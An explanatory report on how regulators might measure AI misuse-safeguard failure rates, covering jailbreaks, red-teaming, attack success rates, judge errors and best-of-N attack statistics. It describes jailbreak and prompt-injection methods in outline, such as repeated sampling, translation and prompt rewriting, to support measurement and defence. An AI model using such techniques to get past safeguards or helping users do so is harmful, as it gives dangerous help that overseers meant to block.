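# Measuring how often AI misuse safeguards fail, for routine reporting to regulators

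## AI safeguards, jailbreaks and what a failure rate would tell a regulator

AI misuse safeguards are the measures developers use to stop people getting harmful help from AI models. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, run separate AI systems that block dangerous ones, ban accounts, and review usage records for signs of abuse. Their strongest safeguards are meant to prevent help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. No developer's safeguards work every time. A regulator might reasonably want each firm to report every quarter how often its safeguards fail, much as factories report their emissions. The usefulness of that figure would depend mostly on what the firm counts as a failure and what total it divides the failures by.

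Safeguards matter more as models grow more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic had gone further, assessing in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help beyond what already available tools provide.

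Blocking whole subjects would be simple, but it would also block much useful work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Security staff search their own software for the flaws an intruder would look for. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Developers often accept more of one error to get less of the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a block on almost all biology queries. In August it retrained the blocking system, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A firm could bring its miss rate to zero by blocking every request, so a regulator who asks for the miss rate also has to ask for the false-positive rate.

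### How the layers work on one request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. Access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system, while system safeguards prevent people who are already on it from getting it to behave harmfully. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn.

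When someone asks a model for help with a step in making a weapon, the developer may already have checked who they are. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. Those safeguards include identity checks, which make it harder for a banned user to open a new account. The person's record can also matter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk.

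A safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful, then checks the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that classifiers check every request to the Fable models and everything else the model reads, such as files and web search results. Running a powerful classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so a developer can first screen the traffic with a classifier that needs less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a simple probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and response together.

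If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still refuse, because the developer has trained it to decline such requests. If it starts to answer, a classifier can cut the response off partway. On the Fable models, a block often leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. The fallback model is currently Claude Opus 5 for biology and Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and both have their own safeguards.

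Other layers act after the exchange. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Staff also analyse past traffic for patterns of misuse, and the developer retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered ways to get around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the phrase "defense in depth" for such a combination, in which no single mechanism is perfect but an attacker has to get past them all.

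### Partial and full failures

Any of these layers can fail. A banned user may open a second account, a classifier may pass a harmful request, the model may comply with it, and a reviewer may overlook the record afterwards. Often a failure at one layer is only partial, because the next layer catches the request and no harm results. In a full failure, harmful help reaches the user. Both are worth counting, but the two counts measure different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, notes that tests of single layers locate particular weaknesses, while tests of the layers together show more clearly how the system will behave in real use.

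Some outcomes are hard to classify as safeguard successes or failures. A classifier may stop a response only after the user has received the first paragraphs. A fallback model may answer the question, which is not a failure if the answer adds nothing to what a search engine offers, but may well be one if it does. Banning a user stops further requests, but the user still has any answers already received.

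A response that gets past safeguards is not always useful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the information may be wrong or too hard for a novice to understand. Getting around safeguards can also make the model less capable. With some of the methods that Anthropic's testers used, a model's score on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74% to as low as 32%, though other methods had less effect. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each response from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for help as good as the model would give without safeguards. Counting full failures requires a threshold on that scale, and the judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure, must apply it consistently.

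### Jailbreaks, red teams and bug bounties

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Full failures can also happen without one. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests that used no jailbreak.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Developers often block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are more likely to catch similar harmful ones. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours.

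The term "universal jailbreak" has no agreed threshold. AISI uses it for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, and by that standard it had found one in every system it had tested. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, automatic or trivial to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt that draws the same answer as unrestricted access would. A technique that works on seven requests in ten could meet AISI's definition but would not meet Clymer's. Two firms that found the same jailbreaks could therefore truthfully report different numbers of universal ones.

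Developers learn about jailbreaks largely by getting people to look for them. In red-teaming, testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. The testers may be the developer's staff, contractors or a public body such as AISI, and some red teams use AI models to generate the attacks. A bug bounty is an open programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, under published rules about what qualifies. Both methods began as ways to find and fix weaknesses, but people now also draw statistics from them. Because testers look where they expect to succeed, it is hard to estimate from their results how common weaknesses are.

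### Failures divided by opportunities

Every version of the statistic has the same form:

failure rate = number of failures ÷ number of opportunities to fail

The best-known failure rate is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacker goals for which the safeguards failed. An attacker goal is one harmful request that a test tries to get answered, and an attempt is one try at it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because published rates usually describe goals rather than single attacks, and that studies are often unclear about how they turned results for single attacks into results for goals. The rate also depends on three choices that the formula doesn't show: what counts as a failure, what counts as an opportunity for one, and how hard and how skilfully the attacker tried.

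What counts as a failure depends partly on the developer's own rules. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as developing exploits, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as fixing known bugs. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two, and Anthropic accepts that they will also block many low-risk dual-use requests. In the episode behind the model's suspension in June 2026, researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that weaker models could also identify. Anthropic treated this as a minor jailbreak because its safeguards should have stopped the request. At a firm that allows such requests, the same response would not count as a failure. A firm could therefore report a higher failure rate simply because its policy is stricter.

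The choice of denominator can change the result even more. Suppose a hypothetical firm's red team produces ten full failures in a quarter, from 2,000 attempts that took 500 hours. The firm's model handled 40 million requests from all its users that quarter.

| Ten failures divided by | Resulting rate | What would halve it, with the safeguards unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 attempts | 1 in 200 | 2,000 more attempts with no chance of success |
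| 500 tester hours | 1 every 50 hours | 500 more hours from testers who find nothing |
| 40 million requests | 1 in 4 million | Twice as much traffic |

The last rate is the least informative because the failures came from the red team and nearly all the requests came from ordinary customers, so it doesn't measure the probability of any specific event. A firm could still publish it, and it would make the safeguards look very effective.

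Two correct failure rates for the same safeguard can give very different impressions. Anthropic reports that red-teamers testing its two-stage classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours. The rate per attempt is about 0.005 in a thousand, which sounds close to perfect. The rate per hour is one high-risk vulnerability for roughly eleven weeks of full-time work by four people, which a well-funded attacker might be willing to pay for.

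The remaining choice concerns the testers' effort and skill. AISI's experts tested two systems released six months apart by trying to get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the earlier system's safeguards, but over 7 hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one's. Because both tests ended with a universal jailbreak, a return that recorded only failures per test would show one out of one each time and omit the roughly fortyfold increase in the time needed. AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did, so a failure rate means little unless the regulator knows who the testers were.

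Clymer and colleagues account for effort by plotting a curve for each red-teamer, with time spent on one axis and harmful requests fulfilled on the other. To get a single number from these curves, a regulator would have to fix a point, such as the share of harmful requests that testers of a stated skill level get fulfilled within 40 hours.

### Three uses for the number

The least demanding use of a failure rate is to follow one firm over time. If the firm keeps the same goals, judge and tester effort, many errors roughly cancel out. For example, a regulator can still see whether failures are rising or falling if the judge misses a fifth of them every quarter. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are useful for comparing the two models on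 the same tests. But OpenAI offers them as evidence of better refusal training, which is only one of its layers of safeguards, so they do not show how many harmful answers would also get past the classifiers.

Trends measured with a fixed test become less reliable over time. Developers train against the jailbreaks they know about while attackers look for new ones, so a firm's failure rate can fall on an old test while its real exposure grows. AISI recommends regular reassessment partly because new jailbreaks keep appearing. But when a firm updates its test, the new results can't be directly compared with earlier ones, so a regulator would probably need results from both an unchanged test and an updated one.

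Comparing firms is harder. The goals, the judge and the testers' effort must match across companies with different products and rules, and a judge's errors cancel only if they are equally large at each firm. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They suggest that no medical journal would accept that, but published attack success rates often differ in this way. One solution is for a single outside body to test every firm. AISI's experts found that two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of time to jailbreak for the same category of request. That comparison is far more believable than one assembled from the firms' own reports.

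The most ambitious use of a failure rate is to trigger an inspection when it exceeds a fixed level, as the US nuclear regulator does with performance indicators for reactors. If 1 in 200 triggers an inspection and 1 in 300 does not, somebody must have grounds for thinking that the difference matters to public safety. Clymer and colleagues sketch how a developer could supply those grounds by converting the effort needed to evade its safeguards into an estimate of expected harm, and acting before that estimate crossed a limit set in advance. The conversion needs facts that a failure rate doesn't include, such as how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them, and part of it relies on surveys of expert judgement. A regulator could avoid most of this by tying the trigger to a change in the firm's own rate, such as a doubling between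 quarters, which would require little more than a sound trend. Either kind of trigger gives the firm a reason to choose whichever way of counting keeps it below the line, such as including 2,000 hopeless attempts that cost very little to run.

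## Scripted tests: the attack success rate

A scripted test sends a model a set of attacks written in advance and counts how many get harmful help. The result is usually an attack success rate. Testers do not adapt the attacks to the model's replies, so they can repeat the test exactly, on many models in one week or on one model every quarter. Because computers do nearly all the work, a scripted test is probably the cheapest way for a regulator to get a failure rate on a fixed schedule.

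### How a test produces a percentage

To measure the attack success rate, testers choose attacker goals and attacks, run the attacks, judge the responses, and divide the number of successes by some total. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a test that the non-profit FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026 on seven models from four developers.

Their 360 attacker goals covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats), with 72 goals in each. Half of the goals stated a harmful purpose openly. The other half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's reason for asking. Two outside specialists reviewed each of these technical requests, and they disagreed most about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial and teaching material. The team avoided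 the most extreme requests, because safeguards may recognise those more easily. A firm that wanted a low failure rate could fill its list with requests that no model would answer.

The team built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500 by hand. The team called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in at least one domain. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the hand-picked attacks (77%) met that standard. The model, goals and judge were the same for both sets, so the difference came from who chose the attacks. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

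Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals would take 540,000 attempts per model. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new goals, and only attacks that passed again went on to the full 72. Most of the later attempts therefore used attacks that had already worked, so dividing all the successes by all the attempts would overstate how often a typical attack succeeds.

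An AI model then gave each response three scores from 0 to 1, for how fully it complied, how closely it addressed the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful if the first two scores reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. The model did not check whether the harmful information was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer could count as a safeguard failure.

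### Rates per attempt and per goal

The last step, division, can give several answers. Suppose a tester has 100 attacker goals and tries the same five attacks on each, for a total of 500 attempts. Thirty attempts succeed, but they cover only 18 goals because more than one attack works on some goals. The most effective attack works on 12 goals.

| Attack success rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
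| Per attempt | 30 ÷ 500 | 6% |
| Per goal, using the most effective attack | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Per goal, best of five attempts | 18 ÷ 100 | 18% |

A firm could truthfully publish any of these as its attack success rate. The 6% is the chance that an attempt picked at random succeeds. The 12% applies to an attacker who already knows which attack works best, and the 18% to one who tries all five and keeps the best answer. For weapons misuse, the 18% is probably the most relevant, because an attacker usually needs only one good answer. But this kind of rate rises with the number of tries the tester allows, so it means little unless the firm also reports that number.

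### Current figures and their definitions

The company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the "chance of a break within one attempt" for attacks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, it was 1.4% and 2.9%. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on each of the two tests, so a regulator could compare firms without relying on the firms' own reports. The attacks include both single messages and longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that single-message and conversation tests rank models differently, so combining them hides some information.

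On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines five tests into one score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score is a weighted average of two rates: the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which counts for more, and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Because the score mixes the two, it is not a failure rate. If refusals counted double, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 92.7. A model that refuses 95% and answers 88% would get the same score, though it fails five times as often on harmful requests. A regulator who used such an index would need the two rates separately.

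For the index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, which may include safety classifiers, but runs open-weight models (those that anyone can download) without classifiers. The firm reasons that a motivated attacker would use them that way. This is sensible for estimating risk, but it means that a difference in scores between a proprietary and an open-weight model doesn't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably.

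MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model does under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define this resilience gap in a draft version of the test:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to ordinary harmful prompts − share of safe responses to the same kind of prompts with jailbreaks added

The subtraction separates weakness to jailbreaks from a general willingness to answer harmful requests. The gap alone can be misleading, though. A model whose share of safe responses falls from 95% to 85% under attack has a gap of 10 points. A model whose share falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5 points, but it gives more than twice as many unsafe responses under attack. MLCommons reports both shares as well as the gap. The October 2025 draft covered only open-weight models and did not name them, so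 it offers a method but no way to compare firms.

In its best-known scripted test, reported in February 2025, Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had trained these safety classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what to block. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. Because Anthropic changed only the classifiers, the lower success rate is good evidence that they stopped most of those prompts. It is much weaker evidence of how well they would stop people who write their own attacks after seeing what the classifiers block.

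The later two-stage version of the system, from January 2026, refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That rate, about 0.0005%, isn't comparable with the earlier attack success rate of 4.4%, because the two figures come from different attackers, prompts and definitions of success.

### How far the settings move the rate

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests, then scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge looked for refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger language model, which scored how specific and convincing each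 answer was.

Averaged over all attacks and models, the attack success rate was 68% when judged by the phrase search, 20% by the classifier and 27% by the language model. The results differed most for an attack that used translation, which scored 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% respectively. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase search and the classifier, and last under the language model. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal, so the phrase search counted them as successes.

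Neither judge is consistently stricter than the other, so a regulator can't simply adjust for the difference. The classifier gave translation a higher success rate than the language model did, but it gave another attack zero where the language model gave 37%.

The attacks' own settings also affected their success rates, enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks on one model. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrote its prompt succeeded on 64% of goals and a second attack succeeded on 32%. The researchers then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the second attack five tries instead of one. The rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the second attack's rose to 66%.

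Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single attack success rate combines quantities that should be reported separately: how fully the model complied, how severe the harm would be, what resources the attack required and how much the result depends on settings. They would also report a curve showing how the rate grows with the number of tries.

Their exact numbers probably don't apply to commercial systems, because the models had only seven or eight billion parameters and no separate safety classifiers. The team did not repeat the full experiment or check the language-model judge systematically against human labels. The judges also did not always score the same response. The classifier scored one response per goal, selected by another program, while the other two judges could consider every response. That selection may explain some of the disagreement.

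The general objection applies to commercial systems, but it doesn't rule out a single figure. A regulator could fix the judge, the number of tries and the other settings in its rules, and treat the result as a rate under those conditions. Official fuel-economy figures for cars work this way. Drivers know their own consumption will differ, but the figures are useful for comparing cars because every manufacturer follows the same test procedure.

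A regulator would also have to specify which safeguards are switched on, because this can greatly change the failure rate. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares several versions of the same model with different safeguards. On a test of screening evasion, an early version without the biological safety classifiers rarely refused requests, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A failure rate for the early version alone would have been alarmingly high, while a rate for the whole system would not have shown that blocking these requests had depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

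The date of the test also matters, because developers change their safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular reruns of 542 expert-written biology prompts. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A figure from that model's launch would have been out of date by then, which is a good reason to report at regular intervals.

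### Errors by the judge

Researchers disagree on what a judge should look for. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies with differing criteria, including the absence of a refusal, a direct reply to the request, and a breach of Meta's or OpenAI's usage policy. A regulator could settle this by choosing a definition, but the judge would still sometimes apply it wrongly.

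Like a safeguard, a judge has a miss rate (here, the share of real failures it overlooks) and a false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses it counts as failures). To measure both, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. Where the judge and the first label disagreed, reviewers labelled the response again without knowing either verdict. In the final count, the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless responses, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. It missed 58 of 246 real failures, a miss rate of 23.6%.

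Even these figures may slightly overstate the judge's accuracy. The reviewers rechecked only the cases where the judge disagreed with the label, so changing a label could only turn a judge's error into a correct verdict. Before the review, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

The two kinds of error push the result in opposite directions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are real failures. With FAR.AI's error rates, the judge would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 21 of the 900 harmless responses. It would report 97 failures, or 9.7%, very close to the true 10%. The errors almost cancel here, but only because the true rate happens to be near 9%. In general:

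observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

With FAR.AI's figures, the denominator is 1 − 0.236 − 0.023, or 0.741. For an observed rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.023) ÷ 0.741, or about 3.6%.

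| Observed attack success rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | Below zero, so indistinguishable from zero |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 75% | 98% |

When the attack success rate is low, false positives make the safeguards look worse than they are, but when it is high, the judge misses enough real failures to make them look better. The error in the bottom row also affects FAR.AI's own results. If the judge's average error rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%, the team's standard for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues accept that their test may have produced more universal jailbreaks than they counted.

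False positives matter most for the strongest safeguards. In the hand-labelled sample, the judge flagged 2 of 100 responses from GPT-5.5, but the labellers found no failures. A firm that relied on the judge would have reported a 2% failure rate. Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is lower still, at 1.4%. If Gray Swan's judge were as fallible as FAR.AI's, that figure would be indistinguishable from zero, and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% would become 4.6%. Gray Swan's judge may well be more accurate, but a regulator would need its error rates to interpret the difference between the two models.

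The correction's accuracy depends on the error rates used in it. FAR.AI's false-positive rate is based on only eight mistakes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 4.4%. Over that range, an observed rate of 5% could mean a true rate from 0.8% to 5.2%. All 246 real failures used to measure the miss rate came from two models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the judge's miss rate on any other model could not be measured.

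The error rates of FAR.AI's judge also varied by subject. It missed 33% of real failures in biology, 19% in chemistry and 11% in cyber. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless chemistry responses but none in biology or cyber. After correcting for these errors, an observed attack success rate of 20% would become about 30% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 23% in cyber. These estimates are rough, especially for biology, where the sample had only 20 harmless responses. But they show that a firm could seem equally secure in two subjects when it is much weaker in one.

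Allowing many tries per goal magnifies false positives, because one wrong flag makes the whole goal count as a failure. A false-positive rate that is tolerable for single attempts can therefore make a best-of-50 rate meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent and it grades 50 responses per goal, it will report failures on about 39.5% of goals even if every response is harmless.

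Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two error rates. Huang and colleagues built a judge that agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how the errors divide between misses and false positives, and the correction needs both rates. A useless judge can also have high accuracy. If a model's safeguards fail on 2% of attempts, a judge that never reports a failure is 98% accurate.

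When a model rarely fails, people can remove most false positives by reading every response the judge flags. In a test of 10,000 attempts with 2% flagged, they would read 200 responses. Finding harmful responses that the judge missed is harder, because someone has to read a random sample of the other 9,800, nearly all of which will be harmless. A regulator could require both checks each quarter, done by people the firm does not employ.

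If the judge's error rates stay constant, they shrink a trend but don't reverse it. With FAR.AI's rates, a true fall of 10 percentage points would appear as a fall of 7.4 points. The danger is that the error rates can change when the model starts giving a different kind of response. For example, a developer might train its model to give partial answers instead of refusing outright. If the judge misses more failures among partial answers, the reported rate will fall even if the model gives as much harmful help as before.

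### Public, private and refreshed tests

Training against a fixed test is easiest when the test is public, because developers can use the exact prompts. Suppose a firm's safeguards fail on 20% of the prompts in a public test. After the firm trains on those prompts, the safeguards fail on only 1% of them, but still fail on 15% of new prompts that use the same techniques. The training lowered both rates, but the public result greatly exaggerates the improvement.

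FAR.AI adapted public techniques into new prompts for its test because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. As models improve generally, older tests can lose their value even if nobody trains on them directly. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue, describes a public set of 995 prompts from human red-teaming conversations, with results for 81 models. The catalogue marks the set as saturated, which usually means that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Saturation doesn't show whether models learned these prompts or became better at refusing in general, but either way a regulator would learn little from another near-perfect score.

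The most direct remedy is to keep the prompts private. Gray Swan does this so that its test items stay out of training data. MLCommons designed its original safety test with two parallel sets, a practice set for developers and an official set that they do not see. A regulator could compare a firm's scores on the two sets. If the firm does much better on the practice set, it has probably tuned its safeguards to those prompts.

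Private tests are harder to check, because outside researchers can't tell whether the goals are really harmful or whether the attacks favour one firm's model. The regulator or an independent auditor would therefore need access. A test also becomes less private as it is used, because the tester has to send the prompts for a commercial model to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Even a firm that isn't trying to cheat might routinely collect suspicious prompts from all its traffic and train its classifiers on them.

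The other remedy is to keep adding new attacks. Gray Swan gets a steady supply from public competitions, in which people attack current models for prizes. New attacks make the test more realistic but make its results harder to compare with earlier ones. Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by measuring both baskets for the same period. A firm could likewise run the old and new tests on the same system in the same quarter. If the old test gave 4% and the new one 10%, the 6-point difference would come from the test, and the regulator could measure later changes from 10%.

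## The statistics of repeated attempts and zero-failure results

A scripted test makes a fixed number of attempts at each attacker goal, but a real attacker can keep trying until something works. The failure rate on first attempts may therefore be much lower than a persistent attacker's eventual success rate. The gap depends on whether failures cluster on a few goals or could happen on any of them, which a single percentage doesn't show.

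### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

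If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 attempts and about 63% after 100. It first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt. For any large k, a one-in-k chance repeated k times also gives about 63%. If a service received a million similar harmful requests a day and answered one in a million on average, it would give at least one harmful answer on about 63% of days.

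The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. Suppose instead that the safeguard always fails on 1% of goals and never on the other 99%. The first-attempt failure rate is still 1%, but retries don't increase the share of goals on which the safeguard fails. The table compares these two cases with one in between.

| Hypothetical system | 1 attempt per goal | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
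|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal breaks on 1% of attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| A tenth of goals break on 10% of attempts, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% of goals always break, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The three systems need different fixes. In the bottom row, the developer has a short list of goals to address. The top row has no such list, so limiting retries, for instance by banning accounts, may help more than retraining on particular requests. If attempts are independent, the top row is also the worst case for a given first-attempt rate, because any variation between goals lowers the figures for repeated attempts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula predicts.

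Real systems tend to fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Prompt injection is a different problem from misuse, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but the arithmetic is the same. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is much too high. One would expect this pattern if some cases were much harder than others.

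Equal first-attempt success rates can also hide differences that appear over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues varied how much randomness Llama 2, an old open-weight model, used in choosing its words. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness had lowered the success rate on some easy goals and raised it slightly above zero on many nearly impossible ones. Those small increases have little effect on the one-attempt rate but add up over 49 attempts. The same team found a published comparison in which one attack had a reported success rate of 89% with 392 attempts per goal, while its rival had a rate of 31% with one attempt per goal.

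A regulator therefore needs the kind of curve that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, showing the share of goals for which the safeguards have failed after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

### What measured curves look like

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known curves of attack success against number of attempts. The researchers sent up to 10,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests to models that are now superseded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. The researchers read every response that their automated judge had flagged, so false positives probably explain little of the rise.

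If every request had been equally hard, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have become 99.5% after 1,000. The real curve was much slower, and for most of the models it roughly followed a power law:

−log(share of goals broken) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. A power law drawn through the two Claude figures would put the share at about 62% after 1,000 attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow rise using the same data. Each request follows 1 − (1 − p)^k, but p varies enormously between requests. Early attempts break the easy ones, and the average then depends on requests with a tiny chance per attempt. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant requests (all of them broke within the permitted number of attempts), and its average rose faster than a power law. The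 shape of a curve is therefore mostly evidence about a system's most resistant requests, which barely affect the first-attempt rate.

A curve measured in 2024 may not describe a 2026 system. In June 2026 the Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with attacks that adapted to refusals. Most of the confirmed jailbreaks came within the first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. Because the revisions built on one another, they are not comparable one for one with the attempts Hughes and colleagues counted.

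Any such curve also depends on the attempts differing from one another, a point *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes about best-of-many rates in general. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending it 1,000 times is no different from sending it once. When Hughes and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers and resent unaltered text requests 500 times, the success rate hardly rose. A firm could flatten its curve by padding the test with near-duplicates. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends reporting the number of distinct responses as a share of all attempts.

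### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Running 10,000 attempts on every goal each quarter would be expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the share of goals broken after 10,000. For text requests, their predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were usually too low for the models that ended with high rates.

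Putting the overall average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because it ignores that some goals are more resistant than others. Estimating p separately for each goal underestimates that chance, because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, when its true rate might be 1 in 500.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured the error of the goal-by-goal shortcut. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and predicted the share broken after 1,000, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The shortcut missed by 12.04 percentage points on average. Their own method missed by 1.66. It assumes that the chances for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between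 0 and 1, and fits that distribution to the number of successes per goal. The prediction is then:

share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (share unbroken after n attempts) × (n ÷ N)^α

The fitted constant α is small when many goals are very resistant. If attackers achieved 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α were 0.3, the formula would predict about 80% within 1,000.

The same experiments showed that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. A regulator who chose a standard attack by its first-attempt success rate could pick the one that is less effective over repeated attempts.

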